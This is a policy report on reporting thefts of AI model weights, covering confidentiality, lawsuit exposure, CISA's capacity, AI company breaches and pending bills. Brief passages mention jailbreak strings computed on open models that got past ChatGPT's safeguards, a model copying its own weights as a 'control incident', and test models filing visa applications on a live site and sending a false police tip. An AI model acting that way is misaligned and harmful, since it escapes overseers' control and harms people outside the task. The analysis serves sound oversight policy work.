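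Both cases began with whistleblowers, not breach reports. The law gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, and the one in the MORSECORP case received $851,000. Neither case shows that the government punished a company for reporting a breach. Contractors that reported their security scores honestly have little to fear from this kind of case, but those that exaggerated have much more to lose if a breach report leads to questions about their security. The contractors with the worst security may therefore have the strongest reason not to report a breach.

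However, companies take a legal risk by not reporting. When the Justice Department announced its initiative, it said it would also pursue contractors that knowingly failed to report breaches. Any engineer who worked on an unreported incident could become a whistleblower.

Companies that come forward may get more lenient treatment. In July 2025 Aero Turbine, which maintains military aircraft engines, and its private equity owner agreed to pay $1.75 million over alleged security failures. The Justice Department gave them credit for disclosing the problem themselves and cooperating. They still had to pay, so the case offers other contractors only limited reassurance.

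Contractors that share information can also get practical help. The Cyber Crime Center has given participants in its voluntary program more than 110,000 hours of free forensic and malware analysis, according to Kalka, and says that 95% of its threat data is not commercially available. This help is very useful to a small manufacturer without its own security team. A leading AI developer needs it less, but might still value classified intelligence about who had broken in.

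The Defense Department may now learn less about contractors' security from sources other than incident reports. It suspended wider use of outside assessors in July, and iTnews' *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) links the program to companies leaving the defense market. Assessors check protections and don't search for past break-ins, but a contractor that expects an assessment has more reason to keep its records in order.

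### Can the government use and protect the reports?

CISA forecasts 210,525 reports through 2033. That is more than 20,000 a year, nearly a hundred times the number of mandatory reports the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center was receiving. The center found it hard to follow up even on those.

CISA must do this after losing about a third of its staff, roughly 1,000 people, in 2025. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported in September that the agency was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild core teams. That would replace only about a quarter of those who left, and new analysts need time to learn the work. Software can sort routine reports, but assessing a report of stolen weights would require people who understand what the thief could do with them.

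A company that gets nothing useful back from CISA has less reason to send more than the minimum. It may also doubt that CISA can keep its report safe, especially after the 2024 intrusion into the agency's own systems.

On 19 January 2024, CISA ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in remote-access products made by Ivanti, a software company. Four days later, an intruder used an Ivanti device to get into CISA's system for chemical plant security, and had access to it on and off until 26 January. The system held plants' security plans and personal details of people the government had screened for links to terrorism. The news site The Record reported in March that hackers had breached CISA, and the agency wrote to the plants in June.

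CISA said that the data was encrypted and that the intruder did not have access to the keys. That makes theft less likely, but the law had required the plants to supply this sensitive information. That law had expired in July 2023, so CISA was still holding the information six months after it lost the authority to collect it.

Reports about weight theft would be at least as attractive to a foreign intelligence service, because they could reveal how a developer stores its weights, which defenses failed and how much investigators know about the intruder. The Defense Department keeps its contractors' reports on a network for information classified as secret, which is harder to reach from outside, but contractors first submit them through an ordinary website.

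### OpenAI's 2023 break-in

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. The *New York Times*, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models.

OpenAI's executives told employees about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had not taken information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI or other law enforcement because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and did not consider the incident a threat to national security.

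OpenAI probably had no duty to tell the government. CISA had not yet proposed its incident reporting rule, and the state laws on AI incidents did not exist. The company could have reported voluntarily, and the 2002 program for critical infrastructure information might have protected a report to the Department of Homeland Security from public disclosure.

The availability of a confidential channel was therefore not enough to get OpenAI to call the FBI. Its executives thought the government did not need to know, and none of the reasons they gave concerned publicity. A stronger promise of secrecy would not have changed that judgment, but a legal duty to report might have led them to call anyway, because the decision would no longer have been theirs. The executives may also have had reasons they did not share with the *Times*' sources.

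OpenAI's decision not to report the intrusion depended on an early guess about who the hacker was. A private hacker can sell stolen material to a government, and a hacker who appears to be private may be working for one. If OpenAI had reported the intrusion, the FBI might have been able to compare it with others.

### Later breaches and leaks at AI developers

Unlike OpenAI, Google referred its case to law enforcement when it found that its engineer Linwei Ding had copied AI trade secrets. The public learned of the theft when prosecutors announced charges in March 2024. Google had identified a suspect and could expect help from prosecutors, which OpenAI perhaps could not. The case still shows that an AI company will sometimes report a theft to the government first, even when a public trial is likely to follow.

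Other security failures at AI companies have become known in several ways.

| Company and date | What happened | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, March 2023 | Someone posted the weights of LLaMA, a model Meta had shared with approved researchers | The files appeared on an internet forum |
| Mistral, January 2024 | A customer's employee leaked the weights of an older model | Users found the files online, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak |
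| Hugging Face, May 2024 | Intruders may have obtained passwords and keys from its service for hosting AI applications | The company announced it and said it had told law enforcement |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | The company left a database with users' chats open to the internet | The security firm Wiz found it, alerted DeepSeek and published its findings |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | An intruder stole some customers' names and email addresses from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier | OpenAI announced it and notified customers |

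The companies that made announcements had users to warn. Hugging Face's customers needed to replace their keys, and OpenAI's needed to watch for fraudulent emails. But in the 2023 OpenAI break-in, the hacker took the company's own secrets, and there were no customers to protect. The theft of unreleased weights would be more like that case.

The two cases that did involve weights are weak evidence of how a developer would react to a serious theft, because Meta and Mistral had already given copies to outsiders, and neither could have kept the leak secret once anyone could download the files.

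### Would anyone know about an unreported weight theft?

A foreign government that stole weights would have no reason to post them online. It could run the model on its own computers, where only its analysts would see the output. Unless the developer noticed the theft and disclosed it, the theft might become known only through a whistleblower, a journalist or US intelligence.

The lack of a publicly confirmed theft of this kind is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. The public record would look much the same whether there had been no thefts or a developer had missed one, reported it to the government in confidence, or told nobody.

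The defense figures can't settle the question because they include only incidents that companies noticed. Eight of the 11 contractors in the Senate inquiry said they knew of no intrusions, but the committee pointed out that they might still have been victims. GAO drew its sample from reports that contractors had filed, so it excluded any incidents they had withheld.

A contractor that hides a breach also risks losing its main customer and facing a fraud case, while a developer with no government contracts risks neither. However, the few leading developers have large security teams and many employees who worry about the misuse of AI, and one of those employees might report a theft even if the company did not. After the 2023 break-in, OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.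 OpenAI later dismissed him for what it called leaking. He said that reason was partly a pretext, and the company denied dismissing him over his security concerns.

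## Should reports of weight theft stay with the government?

There is a strong case for keeping the details of a weight theft confidential while the developer removes the intruder and repairs its defenses. The case for permanently hiding the theft itself is weaker, because other developers, customers and allied governments may have to defend themselves against the stolen model. A bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to report weight theft to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days and would exempt the reports from FOIA, but it would not require the government to publish anything about them.

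### Would secrecy produce better reports?

Supporters of confidentiality argue that companies report sooner and more frankly if they don't expect to see the report in the news. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument in proposing a voluntary national hub where AI labs could report failures, security breaches and other dangerous incidents to the federal government.

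A frank report is risky to write because a plaintiff or prosecutor could use its details to build a case. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says such a report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Other companies could use the same details to prevent the next incident, but a company that expects its report to reach a courtroom will probably have its lawyers cut it to the minimum.

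About half of defense contractors' mandatory reports arrived late despite confidentiality, which weakens the argument for it. A legal duty backed by fines might work better. But although a fine can make a company file a report, it can't easily make the company volunteer an embarrassing detail, such as an engineer's warning that managers ignored. Confidentiality may therefore improve the quality of reports more than it increases their number.

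### Would publicity help thieves?

An intruder who learns from a public announcement that the developer has noticed the breach may erase evidence or switch to a hidden entrance that investigators haven't found. Investigators often watch an intruder for days before acting, so that they can close every stolen account and hidden entrance at once. The banking associations that want the SEC to repeal its disclosure rule argue that early filings can interfere with investigations and that criminals exploit the rule. In November 2023, the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the attack.

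This is a good reason to delay an announcement, but it becomes much weaker once the intruder is out. After a weight theft, it may weaken even sooner because the thief already has the files. Even then, investigators may have a short time to find the files on a rented server before the thief moves them.

Publicizing a theft could also help other attackers repeat it. When the SEC was writing its rule, companies warned that detailed filings would give attackers a road map. The concern applies to AI developers too, because they rent computing power from the same few cloud companies, and a flaw that exposed one developer's weights might expose another's.

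On the other hand, thieves can already read a lot about how to steal weights. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a 2024 study by the research organization RAND that identified 38 distinct ways to do it. An announcement that left out any unrepaired flaws would add little to that list.

Secret reports can also leak. In November 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a breach of a system used by US intelligence agencies. A source said the breach did not affect classified systems. A day earlier, *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered an intrusion into a database that police across the country use to track wanted people and stolen property. The government could keep reports of weight theft on classified networks, but then fewer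 of the people who could act on them could read them.

### Should a report expose the company to lawsuits?

The Trump administration seems to be pursuing two conflicting policies. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes how the administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. But according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent, the White House's task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents.

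As a compromise, CIRCIA keeps the report out of court but lets plaintiffs seek the underlying logs and question employees. This works well when the breach is publicly known. If a theft of weights is kept secret, however, customers and shareholders may not know there is anything to sue over. Secrecy can therefore protect a company from lawsuits that CIRCIA was not meant to block.

### Who needs to know about a stolen model?

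Other AI developers have the most urgent need to know about a theft. A foreign intelligence service that broke into one AI company would probably try the same methods on its competitors, and Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no company can defend against such threats alone. The government can meet much of this need without making the theft public, by sending other developers a technical warning that does not name the victim. But the warning has to arrive quickly, which depends on officials who can understand the report and are free to pass it on.

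Customers who use the stolen model also have a particular reason to know about the theft. Someone with a copy of the weights can privately test ways of manipulating the model, as many times as they like, and then use the best ones against the developer's commercial service. In 2023 researchers used openly available models to compute strings of text that also got past ChatGPT's safeguards, without having ChatGPT's weights. An attacker with the actual weights would have an easier task. A bank that lets an AI agent read incoming email might want to restrict the agent's permissions until the developer replaced the model. The developer could tell such customers in confidence, but if it told thousands of companies, the news would probably leak.

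Allied governments would face the same attacks as the United States if a hostile state removed the stolen model's safeguards and used it for hacking. The US government can warn them through intelligence channels without publishing anything. But it might hesitate to admit that an American company had lost a valuable model, especially to an ally that was deciding whether to buy from that company.

It is less clear that the public needs to know. Most people could do little with the news that a foreign government had copied a model, and attackers can already download capable, openly released models. The news would be more useful to hospitals, utilities and other institutions that have to decide how fast to patch their software. It would also matter to voters and legislators, who are being asked how closely the government should supervise AI developers' security.

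### Who has to explain the failure?

Companies and their government customers have less reason to explain a security failure if few people know about it. If someone stole a model that a developer had adapted for the Defense Department, as in case B, the department would also have to answer for picking the developer, agreeing to the security terms and deciding what data to hand over. A confidential report would therefore go to an agency with its own reasons to avoid embarrassment.

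Hoefer argues for a shared factual record of AI incidents. It would show evaluators what to test for, help insurers work out which protections reduce risk, and help courts tell foreseeable failures from new ones. All three groups are outside the agencies that receive confidential reports.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that accountability doesn't require publicity. Inspectors general, government auditors and congressional committees can examine secret records, as a Senate committee did in its 2014 inquiry into military transport companies before publishing its findings. But that inquiry began only because the committee chose to investigate, and the November 2026 order on federal contractors would make a similar one harder.

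### What the AI Incident Reporting Act would require

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. In his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, he argued that the United States had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with advanced AI. The bill covers dangerous capabilities and uncontrollable behavior as well as stolen weights.

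The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set thresholds for identifying models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The thresholds could be based on a model's capabilities, and the bill sets no minimum revenue, so it could cover a small lab with a powerful model and no customers, which CIRCIA's proposed rule might miss. It would also cover companies that substantially modify someone else's model, if the result meets a threshold.

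**Attempted theft.** Developers would have to report unauthorized access to weights, theft, and attempts that they reasonably judge had a "credible prospect" of success. They would have to report an intruder who started copying the files before engineers cut off access, but not a phishing email that a filter blocked. Because the wording is awkward, a developer could argue that the "credible prospect" test also applies to unauthorized access, and so not report an intruder who got in but had no way to copy anything.

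Developers disagree with some researchers about how far such a duty should go. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, prefers voluntary channels to formal reporting for lower-severity incidents and warning signs. GovAI, a research organization, wants reporting rules to cover near misses, according to Hoefer. The bill takes a middle position by excluding attempts that had no realistic chance of success.

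The bill defines weights as numbers or other internal parts of a model that are "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable" its use. A thief who got only a few of a model's files might not have weights under this definition, though the developer would probably still have to report an attempted theft. The definition also seems to exclude distillation, in which a competitor asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. In April 2026, a White House memorandum described "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation against US developers. The Secretary could add distillation to the list of reportable activity by regulation.

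The developer would have seven days to report from when it knows or reasonably believes that a reportable event has occurred. The Secretary could shorten this deadline, and would have to require faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. A leading model in the hands of a hostile government arguably poses such a risk from the first day. In the example of a theft discovered on 1 March 2027, the ordinary deadline would be 8 March, four days after the developer's report to CISA was due. This gap could also stop one report from satisfying both laws, because CIRCIA's exception requires the other report to be due within a substantially similar time.

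The report would go to the Secretary of Commerce, who could share it with intelligence and law enforcement agencies but would not have to. CIRCIA would probably require Commerce to forward reports of break-ins to CISA within 24 hours anyway, once the law's final rule takes effect.

Some people doubt that the department would handle reports independently. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at Commerce's center for AI standards and safety were informally reporting to a White House office. The bill doesn't say whether that center would receive the reports. Closer ties to the White House could speed up the response to a theft, but could also let politics influence which thefts the government takes seriously.

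Like CIRCIA, the bill exempts developers' submissions from FOIA under Exemption 3 and overrides state and local disclosure laws. The bill protects "information submitted", whereas CIRCIA protects "reports", so Commerce would have a stronger case for withholding its own memos that repeat a developer's account. The bill also preserves attorney-client privilege and the protection for material that lawyers prepare for litigation.

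Nobody could use the report as evidence in a civil or criminal case against the developer that submitted it. Unlike CIRCIA's ban, this one would protect only the developer, so prosecutors could use the report at the thief's trial. A customer suing a cloud provider over the same theft might also be able to use it.

Under the bill, governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. But agencies could use it to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. An agency might rely on this exception to demand better security after a theft, and the developer would object that the demand was a form of regulation. The exception should also allow Commerce to warn other developers, though the bill does not require it to.

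**Notice to Congress.** The Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders of every report, within 48 hours if the risk is imminent or ongoing and within 30 days otherwise. The ten are the Speaker, the House minority leader, the Senate majority and minority leaders, and the chairs of six committees, including the two intelligence committees. The senior minority members of those committees are not on the list.

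This is the bill's main provision for accountability, and it goes further than CIRCIA's monthly briefings, which only have to give numbers and trends. It is also the most likely way for a theft to become public, because the limits on use apply to government agencies but not to members of Congress. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in debate.

The Secretary could fine a developer up to $2 million for a violation, after notice and a chance for a hearing, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. A developer that filed 30 days late could owe up to $60 million. That is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but the daily fines would make it costly to hide a theft for years. Commerce could also demand records, issue subpoenas and investigate.

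The bill does not forbid developers to speak about a theft, and it does not excuse them from SEC filings or state reporting laws.

### The bill's progress and its main rival

The bill, H.R. 9477, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June. In July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed Moran as the bill's only sponsor and showed no amendments. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. If Congress does not pass H.R. 9477 before its current session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse, and Moran would have to reintroduce it in a House under Democratic control.

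Moran has since backed another approach. In July he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill would also require companies to report incidents.

The FRONTIER Act has broader support. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Representative Jay Obernolte. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require any unauthorized access to a leading model's weights to be reported within 72 hours, without the death-or-injury test that excludes most thefts from California's law.

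| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | CIRCIA, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable weight incidents | Unauthorized access, theft and credible attempts | Unauthorized access, modification or copying | Thefts that cause a substantial loss of confidentiality |
| Deadline | 7 days, or sooner if the Secretary requires | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | CISA |
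| Who else is told | Ten congressional leaders, and agencies the Secretary chooses | State attorneys general who ask to receive reports | Other federal agencies, within 24 hours |
| Summary reports | None required | Yearly and anonymized, to Congress and the President | Quarterly, anonymized and public |
| Maximum fine | $2 million a day | $1 million a day | None |

The FRONTIER Act would restrict reports to officials with a specific need to know, but it would let any state attorney general sign up to receive them. Those attorneys general could sue a developer that failed to report. A state official might press a developer harder than a federal agency that buys its models would. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and few state offices have experience guarding secrets that a foreign intelligence service wants.

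### Would designating AI as critical infrastructure help?

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the President to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The group's definition includes model weights, data centers, specialized chips and the systems that deliver AI to customers. It argues that designation would give AI companies a lead government agency, regular exchanges of threat information and common security standards. It says designation would also subject the sector to reporting under CIRCIA.

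The paper's recommendations do not name a lead agency. Jessica Maksimov, one of its two authors, told CyberScoop that CISA makes the most sense because it already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross industries (*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

The designation would probably change reporting less than the group suggests. CIRCIA's proposed rule would already cover large developers as part of the information technology sector. CIRCIA also relies on the 2013 list of sectors, so a seventeenth sector added by memorandum might not fall under the law unless Congress amended it. The main benefit would come after a report arrives, when a lead agency with AI specialists could better judge the theft and warn other developers.

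Two former officials gave CyberScoop other reasons for doubt. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure security at the Department of Homeland Security, predicted a turf war because the Commerce and Treasury departments now play larger roles in AI policy. He compared the situation to the long, unsuccessful effort to designate space systems as a sector. He also pointed to ANCHOR-CI, a program Homeland Security launched in July that lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's risk management center, expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to receive a designation eventually, but said the 16 existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

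### The White House's voluntary approach

President Trump's June 2026 executive order relies on voluntary, confidential dealings between the government and AI developers. This lets officials learn about sensitive matters without waiting for Congress, and a developer can speak freely because it controls what it shares. Because reporting is voluntary, a developer can also leave out a theft without breaking any rule.

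Outsiders can't easily judge how well the approach works. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not released the text. Without the text, the public can't tell whether the government asks developers about stolen weights.

The administration took a firmer line in October, when the Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Anthropic had earlier disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) links the task force's first action to the visa incident. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure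 to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

A task force's demand lacks the legal force of a statute and cannot create a new FOIA exemption. If developers sent their reports to Michael's office, the Defense Department would probably have to rely on Exemption 4 to withhold them. Developers could face strong political pressure to report, with weaker protection than CIRCIA would give them.

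The day after Michael's appointment, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to Hoefer, the practices distinguish a cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system or information, from a "control incident", in which the AI system is the source of the problem. A spy copying weights is a cybersecurity incident, while a model copying its own weights without instructions could be a control incident and may be both. A reporting process designed for misbehaving models could therefore miss a theft by humans.

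### Publishing after a delay

The government could keep a report confidential at first and publish the main facts later. The Attorney General can already delay SEC filings in a somewhat similar way, for up to 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary national security cases 60 more.

AT&T received such delays in 2024. In April it learned that hackers had copied records of calls and texts by nearly all of its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, which gave investigators time to work, and police had caught at least one suspect by the time AT&T disclosed the theft in July. Customers still found out within three months of AT&T learning of the theft.

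A similar rule for stolen weights could apply to private developers, which don't have to report to the SEC. It would have to set a firm limit on how long disclosure can be delayed, because officials can always find a reason to wait longer, and stolen weights stay dangerous for as long as the model is useful. The developer could publish the date of the theft and the model involved without revealing how the thief got in.

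The date from which a delay is counted also matters. In another incident that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The delay was short if counted from Anthropic's discovery, but the police had had the false tip since July. A developer that took a year to notice a theft would need to disclose the dates of both the theft and its discovery, or the public would underestimate how long the thief had had the model.

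### Anonymized summaries

Anonymized summaries work well in industries with many companies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries and treats the reporter's anonymity as one of seven design choices. Pilots have sent confidential reports of mistakes to a NASA program since 1976, and NASA publishes versions without identifying details. Thousands of pilots fly similar planes, so readers can learn from a mistake without guessing who made it.

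There are so few leading AI developers that a summary could easily reveal the victim. Removing enough detail to prevent this could leave little more than a count of incidents.

Annual summaries would also arrive too late to help anyone defend against a particular stolen model. The FRONTIER Act's first summary would be due by January 2028. The summaries would mainly help Congress see whether thefts were becoming more common. Another House bill would create a national database of voluntary reports of AI flaws, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. The database would help developers learn about weaknesses before a theft, but because reporting would be voluntary, it could not show how many thefts had occurred.

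### Sharing among developers

Developers can also warn one another directly. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to share information about threats, including unauthorized access to their models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that it is unclear how members use the agreement.

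Direct sharing is fast and reaches people who understand the technology. An engineer who receives the address of a server a thief used can search their company's logs within minutes. But a developer may not want competitors to know that it has lost its best model, and a voluntary agreement doesn't require it to tell them. The agreement also leaves out companies that haven't signed, which may be the ones with the weakest security. Customers and allied governments get no warning unless a member passes it on.

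The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust claims when they exchange technical signs of an attack, but it is temporary. Making it permanent would let developers' lawyers approve a warning more quickly.

### Independent review

Independent investigators could read the confidential reports and later publish an explanation of what went wrong. The United States had a body of this kind for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered to be set up in 2021 after the SolarWinds operation. Its members were officials and security experts from private companies.

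The board's best-known investigation concerned Microsoft. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to pose as legitimate users and read the email of senior US officials, including the Commerce Secretary. That September Microsoft published a theory of how the hackers got the key. It later told the board that the theory was inaccurate, but did not correct its public account until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. The board's report, released the next month, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

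Microsoft's correction is probably the best evidence that outside review can get explanations that confidential reporting would not. Microsoft had already disclosed the intrusion and was working with the government, but it made the correction because someone outside the company kept asking and was going to publish the answer.

The board had serious weaknesses. It could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies to cooperate, and some of its members worked for competitors of the companies it might investigate. It was also easy to abolish. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US phone companies.

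A board for stolen weights would need a firmer legal basis and the power to compel evidence. It could borrow a rule from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. Plaintiffs suing for damages can use the facts NTSB investigators gather as evidence, but not the NTSB's conclusions about the cause. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to explain a theft in public, but plaintiffs suing it for damages could not use the board's conclusions as evidence.

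A bill published on Senator Mark Warner's website (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have the Secretary of Commerce set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST. NIST has the technical staff for the board's work, but it is part of the Commerce Department. If Commerce also received developers' confidential reports, the board might have to investigate whether its own department had ignored a warning.
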